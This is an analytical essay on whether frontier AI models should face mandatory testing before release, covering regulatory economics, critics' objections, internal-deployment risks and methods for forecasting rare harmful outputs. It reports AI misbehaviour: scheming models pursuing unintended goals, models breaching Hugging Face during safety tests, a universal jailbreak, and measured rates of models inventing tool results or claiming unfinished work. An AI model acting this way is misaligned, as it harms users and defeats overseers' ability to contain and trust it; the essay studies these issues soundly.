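Economists usually propose a tax equal to the harm for such problems. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this fails when developers are more optimistic than everyone else and the regulator cannot observe what they believe. A developer that expects its product to do little harm also expects to pay little tax, so the tax does not deter it from releasing the product. The best policy in their model has two stages. The regulator first either permits release or orders a trial on a limited number of users. After a trial, it either permits release to everyone or requires the developer to withdraw the product.

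The model even has room for the view that only broad use reveals a product's dangers. A trial on μ₁ users produces information with probability

(μ₁/κ)^α,

where κ is the number of users at which information becomes certain, and α is a number below 1 that describes how quickly small trials become informative. Setting κ equal to the whole population means that only full release is sure to reveal anything. Yet a trial on 1% of the population would still have a 63% chance of producing information if α were 0.1, and a 10% chance if α were 0.5. (These values of α are illustrations, not estimates.) Much therefore turns on how fast people learn from limited use, which the bare claim that "broad use reveals more" leaves open.

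This is a good argument for some compulsion, but not specifically for expert testing before release, because the trial in the model is a limited release to ordinary users. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume, rather than show, that developers are the optimistic ones. And the recommended policy has changed with the model. An earlier version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023), found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was sufficient on its own, and favoured combining tests with liability for harm, provided the tests were cheap.

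Companies do not always behave as the premise suggests. Anthropic restricted Mythos when it could have sold it widely. Guerreiro and colleagues recall that when they first presented their paper, many found it implausible that a firm would limit a release to learn about risks to society. Companies may also have selfish reasons to want regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. That suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford tests that might ruin a small one, and Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents. But it is compatible with the premise, because a company may want light scrutiny for itself and a heavy burden for its competitors. That is another reason not to let it design the tests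 alone.

### Testing that developers can abandon

Mike Sexton of Third Way, a Washington think tank, argues against relying on goodwill in *Check Before Launch* (2026). He points out that under a voluntary framework AI labs can "walk away at any time", which Americans would not tolerate from other industries whose products may endanger the public. He also calls most labs responsible and cooperative, so his worry is about what could happen. The worry is fair, because a developer has most reason to walk away when it expects a bad result. A voluntary scheme could therefore work well for years and still fail with the model that most needed testing.

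Sexton does not discuss one drawback of mandatory testing, which is that developers may be less willing to hand over a model without its safeguards if the tester can forbid the release. Lawyers might then decide what the tester sees. Sexton would probably answer that the government can already stop a release, as it did when it used export controls against Fable 5 in June 2026, and that a company should fear improvised decisions more than a known procedure.

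### What Third Way wants from vetting

Sexton lists eight attributes of a good framework. Vetting should be mandatory for every lab that wants to release a frontier model in the United States, and comprehensive enough to determine whether the model is safe to release. It should start during development and continue after release, and it should be tiered, so that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get the model first. Decisions should be flexible, with expiry dates and, where possible, a way for officials to reverse them. The process should be as transparent as is practical, should not be so burdensome that it deters competition, and should use both classified and unclassified information.

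Several of these attributes make sense only if tests miss things. If a test at release could settle whether a model was safe, nobody would need to keep testing it or to give defenders a head start. Sexton writes that "deeming a model safe is an assessment, not a scientific fact." In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues had similarly proposed a separate category for models in which testers had found no severe risk but remained notably uncertain. A developer could release such a model, with careful monitoring for perhaps a year, and would repeat a lighter assessment every few months. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" statement in August 2026 would have been harder to put in this category, because the evidence already pointed towards danger.

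The attributes also conflict with each other. If officials block a model because of secret intelligence, the public cannot tell whether the decision rests on evidence or on political favour, which is Sexton's main complaint about present practice. He could reply that a court or a congressional committee might see the intelligence. A comprehensive review may also take too long for developers, who release new models every few months.

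### What an outsider adds

Outside testers have the obvious advantage of independence. A developer's own testers may be excellent, but their employer has already spent heavily on the model and wants to sell it. Anthropic (2026) states in its *Advanced AI Framework* that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposes that an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement about the level of risk. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best at random. Independence matters most when a result is ambiguous, because a tester's hopes are then most likely to affect the verdict. It is unclear how independent evaluators can be of companies that pay them and grant them access.

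Some outsiders also know things that developers do not. A company can hire biologists, but it ordinarily cannot find out what an intelligence service knows about a particular group's plans or what help that group still needs. A model's answer might be dangerous to give to that group even if it is harmless in general. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models.

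Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, relies on this point to argue that the government must do the outside testing. In Washington on 17 November 2026, he said that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk. A bill he introduced that month would have the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, review powerful models before release. His point about clearances is strong for weapons and cyberattacks but weaker for other failures, such as a model that deceives its users, where a private specialist may know as much as any official. More money could also remedy the lack of capacity, which government testers may share. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal also preferred a new public body to private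 testers, though he was willing to consider either, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

Outside testers can also compare models from different developers before release, whereas a company can test its rivals' models only once they are public. A body that tests everyone's models can use the same tasks for each and notice when one departs from the trend, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos. Comparison also makes unequal treatment easier to spot. If officials block only one of two models that do equally well on the same attack, they need to explain why.

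### Why an outsider might find what a developer missed

The developer built the model, has every version of it and can spend months testing it. If the developer still does not know what the model can do, why would an outsider with less time and less access know better?

An outside tester can be useful without knowing the model better than its developer does. It only has to find something the developer missed, and people with different training look in different places. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 although OpenAI had built the safeguards and knew them far better. A law could also require developers to give outside testers more access. Anderljung and colleagues ask that these testers have enough expertise, access, money and time, and warn that a shallow audit may create false assurance.

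Another answer is that an outsider can examine the developer's reasoning as well as its model. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend them to outside experts. Suppose a developer says that its model cannot help a novice with a dangerous task because the model failed at one difficult step. An expert might see a way around that step, which would show that the developer does not know whether the model could help, even if the expert found no new capability.

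If accepted, this argument goes further than Amodei wants to go, because it makes ignorance a reason to halt development as well as a reason to test. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers might be able to justify such assumptions for misuse by people, but see no present way to justify them for the full abilities of a model acting on its own. They think regulators should halt development when the assumptions lack adequate support.

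### When an imperfect test is worth its cost

The more moderate reply is that a test need catch only some dangers to be worth having. An example with invented numbers shows what this depends on. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has a serious danger which its developer's own tests missed, and that releasing it in that state would cause $20 billion of harm. An outside test catches such a danger 30% of the time, and the developer then prevents all of the harm. The expected benefit is

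0.02 × 0.30 × $20 billion = $120 million.

Let the test cost $50 million, including the delay. Suppose also that it wrongly flags 5% of safe models, and that each false alarm costs $500 million because a useful product is held up. The expected cost is

$50 million + 0.98 × 0.05 × $500 million = $74.5 million.

The test is worth about $45 million more than it costs, although it catches only 30% of the dangers. It would break even if it caught about 19%. So it is a mistake to reject a test merely because it misses most dangers.

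However, the result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the chance of a hidden danger is 1% instead of 2%, the same test loses about $15 million. Nobody knows the true chance for a new model, so the ignorance that motivates the test also makes it hard to prove that the test is worth its cost. Supporters can argue that the harm could be far more than $20 billion, while opponents can argue that the delay could cost far more than $50 million if the model would have helped doctors or defenders. The result also depends on the kind of law, because a false alarm costs less when the developer only has to disclose it than when a regulator blocks the release.

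The calculation leaves out the harm that false reassurance can cause. In the example, dangers that the test misses still cause an expected $280 million of harm. That harm will grow if a clean result leads the developer to relax its safeguards, or leads hospitals and banks to trust the model more than they should. An increase of about a sixth would cancel the benefit of testing. Barnett and Thiergart accordingly think developers should probably run the tests even when they cannot justify the tests' assumptions, but should not then use the results to argue that a model is safe.

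## The view that a required test at release would not deliver safety

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would let developers release advanced AI models only after the models were "proven safe", as new drugs must be. The White House soon softened this position, and the June executive order set up a voluntary process instead. Hassett's remark drew objections, some of which critics of AI regulation had been making for years. Most of these objections are to requiring approval before release, and they apply less strongly to a rule that only requires developers to test their models and disclose the results.

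The objectors also disagree with one another. Some doubt that a test could find the dangers, while others think it would cost too much even if it could. A third group thinks testers would examine the wrong thing, or examine it too late.

### Risk and uncertainty

Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, replied to Hassett in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (2026). He argues that a drug's risks, however complex, have limits that researchers can measure, because its chemical properties are fixed. A language model responds to an almost unlimited range of requests, so nobody can list everything that might go wrong, let alone estimate the odds. Lyons calls the first case risk and the second uncertainty.

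The distinction comes from a colleague, Bronwyn Howell, whose *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) argued that rules based on managing risk cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors* (2024) adds that regulators always know less than the companies they oversee, and that AI companies themselves are still learning what they have built. Lyons concludes that if developers with full access to their models cannot predict or eliminate failures such as hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), a government could hardly certify a model as safe. A certificate might reduce some risks, but would give "at most a false sense of security".

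The argument works better for one meaning of "uncertainty" than for another. Lyons means "unknown unknowns", which nobody has imagined. Testers can do little about those because they don't know what to look for. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* uses the term for outcomes that people can imagine but cannot assign probabilities to. For example, everyone can imagine a model that helps an attacker break into a power company, and a tester can check whether a model is able to do this without knowing how likely an attack is.

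Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that success on a test proves a model has an ability, but failure proves very little. In one published test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. Certifying the model as harmless because of the 5% result would have been a serious mistake, although the first test did correctly show that it could exploit some of the flaws.

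Lyons has a good argument against certifying safety but a much weaker one against requiring developers to look for named dangers. Hallucination is a poor example for his purpose because it is a known, common failure that researchers can count. If a model invents facts in 400 of 10,000 test answers, its rate for questions of that kind is about 4%, give or take 0.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Nobody can predict which answers will be false, but the same is true of which patients will react badly to a drug. Lyons himself mentions studies suggesting that newer models hallucinate more, which researchers could learn only by measuring. One way to estimate such unwanted behaviour before release is to replay past conversations through the new model, the method used in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

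Lyons also praises Anthropic for discovering the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview through its own testing. The testing found these abilities even though nobody could list everything else the model might do. If a company can find a specific danger this way, a law can at least require other companies to look for it.

Approval could still create a false sense of security, even if the regulator certified only what testers did, for instance that they spent six weeks trying and failing to make a model carry out four kinds of attack. People may read "approved" as "safe" whatever the small print says, and a regulator who must answer yes or no cannot avoid giving that impression. This risk is smaller under a law that only requires developers to publish their results, because no official vouches for the model.

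Barnett and Thiergart share Lyons's concern about dangers that nobody has imagined. A language model trained partly on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human expert would think to ask about. They conclude that tests should not be the main way to ensure AI is safe, but that test results can justify stronger safeguards and warn society of coming dangers.

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, treats uncertainty as a reason to regulate. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he notes that governments already act on climate change and pandemics without knowing the exact odds. When a technology carries a real chance of catastrophe, he recommends the maximin rule, which is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule doesn't require probabilities, so it seems well suited to this problem.

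However, maximin takes no account of what a policy gives up. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns of serious problems when avoiding the worst case imposes high costs or eliminates large benefits. Maximin may not even favour caution, because delay also has a worst case, such as an epidemic that the withheld model would have helped to stop. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) asks officials to weigh the worst result of releasing a technology against the worst result of withholding it, and allows them to block release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. On this account, which comes from Lyons's own institute, officials can still block a release under uncertainty, but the decision is a matter of judgement, and a test that reveals even one dangerous ability would help them make it.

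### What approval would cost

Someone can object to a required test on grounds of cost without assuming that the test fails. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, collects several cost objections in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also presents several. Its title refers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines.

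The essay's main argument is that slow approval causes deaths. The FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol, a beta blocker, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. It did not approve the drug for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. According to the essay, experts estimate that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths each year. The essay attributes the delays to the FDA's incentives. Officials are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone, but not for the uncounted patients who die waiting for a good one, whom the essay calls an "invisible graveyard".

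An AI regulator would probably face the same incentives, so this part of the comparison is persuasive. The figures are less persuasive because the essay uses a poor measure of how long a regulator takes. It compares the 10 to 15 years needed to bring a drug to market with the 10 to 15 months for which an AI model is typically current, but the drug figure starts with the discovery of the compound and includes years of research and trials. Castro has a better example in the five to nine years that the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review the safety of new aircraft. A review of that length would last longer than several generations of AI models.

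Waiting for a model also differs from waiting for a drug because users still have the previous model, while an American patient in 1967 could not get propranolol at all. If a regulator held every model for two months, users would always be two months behind, and they would go without the new model's improvements for that time. That loss is small when models improve gradually, but it could be large if the new model would have found flaws in a hospital's software that the old one missed. Early access for defenders would reduce the loss, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* considers such access reasonable.

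This objection depends largely on ignorance of what models can do. Regulators delay good products mostly because they cannot yet tell them from bad ones. A quick test that made no mistakes would hold up only dangerous models, so almost no one would die waiting for a useful one. Better tests should therefore reduce this harm, though an accurate test that took months would still cause some delay.

Lyons also raises the advantage that required testing would give large firms, which depends more on the price of a test than on its accuracy. He adds that licensing pushes firms to make their products more alike. A law can exempt small companies. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay skeptical of such laws, notes that California's SB 53 requires safety reports before release only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption protects competition, but it also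 frees any small company that builds a dangerous model from the requirement.

Castro objects that requiring companies to get permission to release a model turns technical decisions into political ones. He points to Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all the company's new models. Better tests would help somewhat, because clear results leave officials less room for favouritism, but someone would still have to decide how much danger is too much.

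US officials have interfered with releases without any testing law, which is a difficulty for this objection. In June, the White House used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI reportedly delayed GPT-5.6 at its request. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who opposes approval regulation, concluded in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that this improvised control might be worse than approval regulation. The FDA must at least decide on technical grounds through an established process, but Anthropic had to negotiate in private, with no published standard to meet. The White House also intervened over Mythos, with a request that Anthropic could in theory have ignored because it had no legal force. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calling that arrangement "an informal, highly improvised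 licensing regime". Londoño wants Congress to pass a statute that limits officials' power. Castro compares approval regulation with a government that leaves releases alone, which has not been the real alternative since June.

The free-speech objection would apply even if tests were perfect. Castro regards models as information products, closer to publishing than to medicine, and American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* likewise says that requiring approval would probably be a prior restraint, the legal term for forbidding speech in advance. Neither essay cites a court ruling on AI models, so the strength of the objection is hard to judge. It is stronger against letting a regulator forbid release than against requiring developers to run tests and report the results.

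The argument from foreign competition would also hold even if a test identified every dangerous American model. Castro expects that other countries will keep producing advanced models and that criminals will download them, so American firms would bear the burden while determined attackers used foreign models. The strength of this argument depends on how far freely available models lag behind the leading ones. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put the gap at a few months at most. A ban could not keep an ability from attackers for longer than that, but a few months' warning would still help defenders.

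### Is safety a property of the model?

A different objection applies to voluntary and compulsory tests alike. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argues that for most kinds of misuse, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how someone will use it. They give the example of phishing emails, which trick readers into opening a harmful link. Such an email may only mention an approaching deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm comes from the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the model could avoid writing any phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

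The same difficulty arises with biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist would need to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, and with disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research which found that true but misleading material contributed about 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false material. A model that produced only true statements could therefore still help a propagandist, who could use it to summarise real news stories, adding the misleading context separately.

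Performance also depends on context. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own validation but badly in hospitals.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to act on the model itself and sometimes on the system or setting around it. He wrote that choosing between them takes skill and care, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is less sweeping than its title. They limit their main claim to misuse, and they accept that a model should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

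A test can measure an ability without settling whether the model is safe, so the disagreement matters less for testing than it first appears. Whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided depends on the model and its tools, but how much harm follows depends on who uses it and how good the defences are. A regulator learns almost nothing from finding that a model can write phishing messages, because any competent writer can. Finding that a model can discover unknown flaws in thousands of programs is more informative, because very few people can do this and defenders would want to know that a model could.

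Narayanan and Kapoor want more of this kind of testing. They would use red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than to ask whether anyone can misuse a model, since they think the answer is always yes. They also want outsiders to lead the work, because a developer that discovers its model can automate a whole cyberattack may have no way to prevent it, and would then have to admit to releasing a dangerous tool. It would be "much better for [developers] to not find out in the first place". This is a strong argument for outside tests, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that any test could show a model to be safe.

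### Danger before release

In January 2025, the private evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended. A test just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier.

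*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Staff may also use a more dangerous version than the public gets. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let models change experimental code or start training runs. A test of the public version, with its filters and limited permissions, would not show what the internal version might do.

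Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote in July 2026 that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," because a capable model with bad goals would cause harm during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), which quotes him, reports that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, during safety tests the week before. The breach supports Hobbhahn's point, but it also shows that testing earlier is not enough if the test itself can cause the harm. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that tighter containment and monitoring help, but that it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

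Hobbhahn had already helped write a plan for oversight inside companies, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025). He and his coauthors were most worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer does not share. If a company used a scheming model for AI research, the model could influence its successors before anyone outside the company had seen it. They recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use and restrict who may use the model and for what. A board would supervise these decisions, and the company would share its test results with selected government agencies.

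A test at release still has some use. METR calls such testing probably necessary, though insufficient, and agrees that it can prevent many harms, including criminals' use of a model that a company offers online. Hobbhahn's more sweeping claim is convincing only for dangers that come from the model itself, because a criminal outside the company still has to wait for release or steal the model.

*Beware delaying public deployment* goes further than METR by arguing that a release test can do harm. If a regulator delays only the public version, the company can keep using the model to build the next one while everyone else falls further behind. The public then knows less about what AI can do, and power becomes more concentrated. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, and the public still had no access four months later. The essay recommends against delaying release without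 also slowing development and internal use.

The author holds this view tentatively and accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The argument depends on the company continuing to use the model while the public waits. A test required before internal use would not widen the gap in the same way, because the company and the public would both have to wait for the result.

Moving the test earlier has its own difficulties, because a model may pass gradually from an experiment to a tool the whole company relies on, with no single date like a release to tie the test to. Kwon and Casper note that laws in California and New York require risk assessments when a company uses a model "extensively" internally, but do not define the word. A company might also assess a model in January, train it a little further every day, and be using a quite different model by March.

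A regulator that steps in earlier has less to test. David Janků, in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to demand guarantees before development starts. No model would exist to examine at that stage, so the decision would depend on forecasts. Barnett and Thiergart think such forecasts rest on unjustified assumptions. Developers hope milder abilities will appear first and give warning of dangerous ones, but the two might appear together. Barnett and Thiergart nevertheless share METR's concern, because training or internal use of a powerful model with bad goals could lead to catastrophe before a later test caught the problem.

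### What the objectors would do instead

Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on companies' concern for their reputations. Courts would learn from each case which uses and designs cause injury, and industry standards would follow. Howell suggests insurance, along with rules for particular uses. Lawsuits and insurance can deal with harms that nobody foresaw, which a test cannot. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it helps only if the victim can trace the harm to a company that is able to pay. Insurance also has trouble with the uncertainty that Howell describes, because an insurer that cannot estimate how often and how much it will have to pay must guess at a premium or refuse cover.

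Liability may also discourage testing, much as Narayanan and Kapoor feared, because a developer that would pay more for harm it knew about has a reason not to look for it. If courts instead punished developers for failing to test, they would have a reason to do it, but judges would have to decide what counts as adequate testing, which is much the same task that Lyons doubts a government agency could perform.

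Castro would give CAISI more money to test models by agreement with developers. This would keep the cooperation that a compulsory scheme might lose, without creating a formal power to block releases. It would not answer Lyons's objection, because voluntary tests are no better than compulsory ones at finding dangers nobody has imagined.

Kapoor and Narayanan focus mostly on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI is abnormal partly because some of its risks are unknown even to its developers, and that this justifies extraordinary government action. Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them,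 and bypasses normal lawmaking. By that standard, a test that could block a model's release would be extraordinary in the first two respects, but not in the third if Congress enacted it. They regard voluntary evaluation before release as a milder step that could give defenders time to prepare.

Their proposals include paying experts to find flaws in the software of schools and hospitals, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work against any attacker, whether the model came from an American company, a foreign one or no company at all. They also help against some dangers that testers missed. Kapoor and Narayanan cite tools that have long searched software for flaws faster than any person could. Both attackers and defenders had these tools, and defenders came to use them routinely.

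The weakness of resilience is that someone has to organise and pay for it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has a poor record at this, and that many agencies and businesses would have to act together. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* still called resilience the most neglected defence. Experts also disagree on what the word covers. ITPro asked more than 50 of them for *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean* (2026), and their answers ranged from restoring deleted files to satisfying regulators. A hospital preparing for new attacks also needs to know what the next models can do, and it can learn this in advance only if somebody tests them.

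Earlier oversight is the only one of these remedies that could stop a model from causing harm inside the company that built it. It is also the most intrusive, because officials would need to know about unreleased products and trade secrets, and could interfere with research as well as sales. Castro's objections about delay and politics would therefore apply more strongly to METR's proposals, if governments made them compulsory, than to a test at release.

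## How well tests predict behaviour in use

Much of the disagreement over mandatory testing is about how closely a model's behaviour in tests matches its behaviour in use. Researchers at AI companies and universities have begun to measure this, some by forecasting failures too rare to show up in a test and others by replaying real conversations through a new model. These methods give fairly good estimates of how often ordinary failures will happen. They are much less useful for predicting what will happen when an attacker keeps trying. They also depend on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use, which recent measurements give reason to doubt.

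### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

A test set usually holds hundreds or thousands of questions, while a popular model answers billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures at the larger scale from a test in which none occurred. For example, if none of 100 attempts to get forbidden instructions out of a model succeeded, they want to know whether any of 10,000 similar attempts would.

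The method works because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers estimate how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, which they call the question's elicitation probability. The direct way to find it is to ask the question many times and count how often the behaviour appears. A question that the model refuses at first may still get a harmful answer once in a thousand attempts. Knowing the elicitation probability helps a tester distinguish a model that nearly failed from one that never came close.

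The researchers then look only at the most dangerous questions. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one question in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, which statisticians also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood, suggests that when n is large

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are positive constants that depend on the model and the kind of question. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten most dangerous questions in the test, then apply the formula to values of n far larger than the test.

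Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, one question in 100 gets a harmful answer at least once in 10,000 attempts, and the most dangerous question gets one once in 1,000 attempts. As n rises from 100 to 1,000, −ln Q(n) falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Under the formula, it falls by another quarter each time n grows tenfold, to 5.18 at 10,000 questions and 3.89 at 100,000. The last figure corresponds to a probability of e^(−3.89), or about 2%, so testers should expect the most dangerous of 100,000 questions to get a harmful answer about one time in 50. If they had asked each of their 1,000 questions only once, they would very probably have seen no harmful answers.

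Small probabilities also add up. If p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of n questions, and users ask each question once, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 questions that each succeed one time in 50,000, this comes to 86%, although no single question looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on four of Anthropic's models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Another model wrote 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast how dangerous the worst of up to 90,000 questions would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve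 to the scores of all the test questions, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are worse than overestimates here because they reassure the developer.

In most of these trials, the researchers calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. This takes less computation than asking each question thousands of times, but it ignores every other way of putting the same information. In a smaller experiment, they collected real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. They predicted whether the most dangerous question would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

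The forecasts assume that the test questions come from the same source as the questions users will ask, and that attackers do not change their approach in response to the model's answers. Neither assumption may hold for a determined criminal. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas going from a thousand test questions to a billion messages takes six. They think the method could extend that far with only slightly more extrapolation. But when they used it to choose between automated attackers, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. Each forecast also relies on only ten questions, so a few unrepresentative questions can change the result considerably.

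### Measuring small probabilities cheaply

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing a model on one answer per question can miss harmful behaviour. The researchers put 313 harmful questions, with no jailbreaks, to five small models whose files anyone can download. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When the researchers collected 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

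Collecting 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues build an unsafe version of the model by shifting its internal calculations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sample from the unsafe version and then correct for its being unsafe, a technique called importance sampling. If k is the number of answers, the estimated probability of harm is

(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all answers x,

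where h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write that answer, and q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version would. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and that it was 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. The estimate is then (50/500) × (1/1,000), or one in 10,000. Testers who took 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95% chance of seeing nothing. In the experiments, the technique matched direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

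Because each estimate took little compute, the researchers could also test the effect of rewording a question. They had another model paraphrase each question 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer, but one paraphrase raised this to 28%. A tester who happened to use the original wording would have reported that the model was very safe.

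Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the paraphrases to forecast the worst results among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was a fairly easy test because they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every question had versions in both groups. The method also requires access to the model's files and a second model to judge which answers are harmful. So far they have tried it only on small models that do not reason at length before answering. It improves on the measurements that went into the 2025 forecasts, but it does not address attackers whose questions are unlike any in the test.

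### Replaying real conversations

Researchers, or models they prompted, wrote the questions in both papers. OpenAI can improve on this because it knows what its users type. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested whether they could forecast a new model's failures from conversations with the previous one. They cut off a real conversation after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the reply. Another model grades the reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the team checks after release by applying the same graders to the new model's real conversations.

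The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the rest were behaviours such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

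OpenAI already had a set of difficult test prompts covering nine of the categories, chosen from real conversations because earlier models had misbehaved in them. Across the three changes of model, misbehaviour rates in individual categories among these nine rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any prompt, so the test could not show a change. When small changes are included, the gap narrows, with the simulation correct in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

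The simulation also forecasts the rate, which the difficult prompts were not designed to do. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

The team set itself a harder comparison by registering in advance the hypothesis that its forecasts for GPT-5.4 would beat the simple assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. They did not. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The figures that Williams and colleagues give for some of the categories show how uneven the forecasts were:

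| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain things as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
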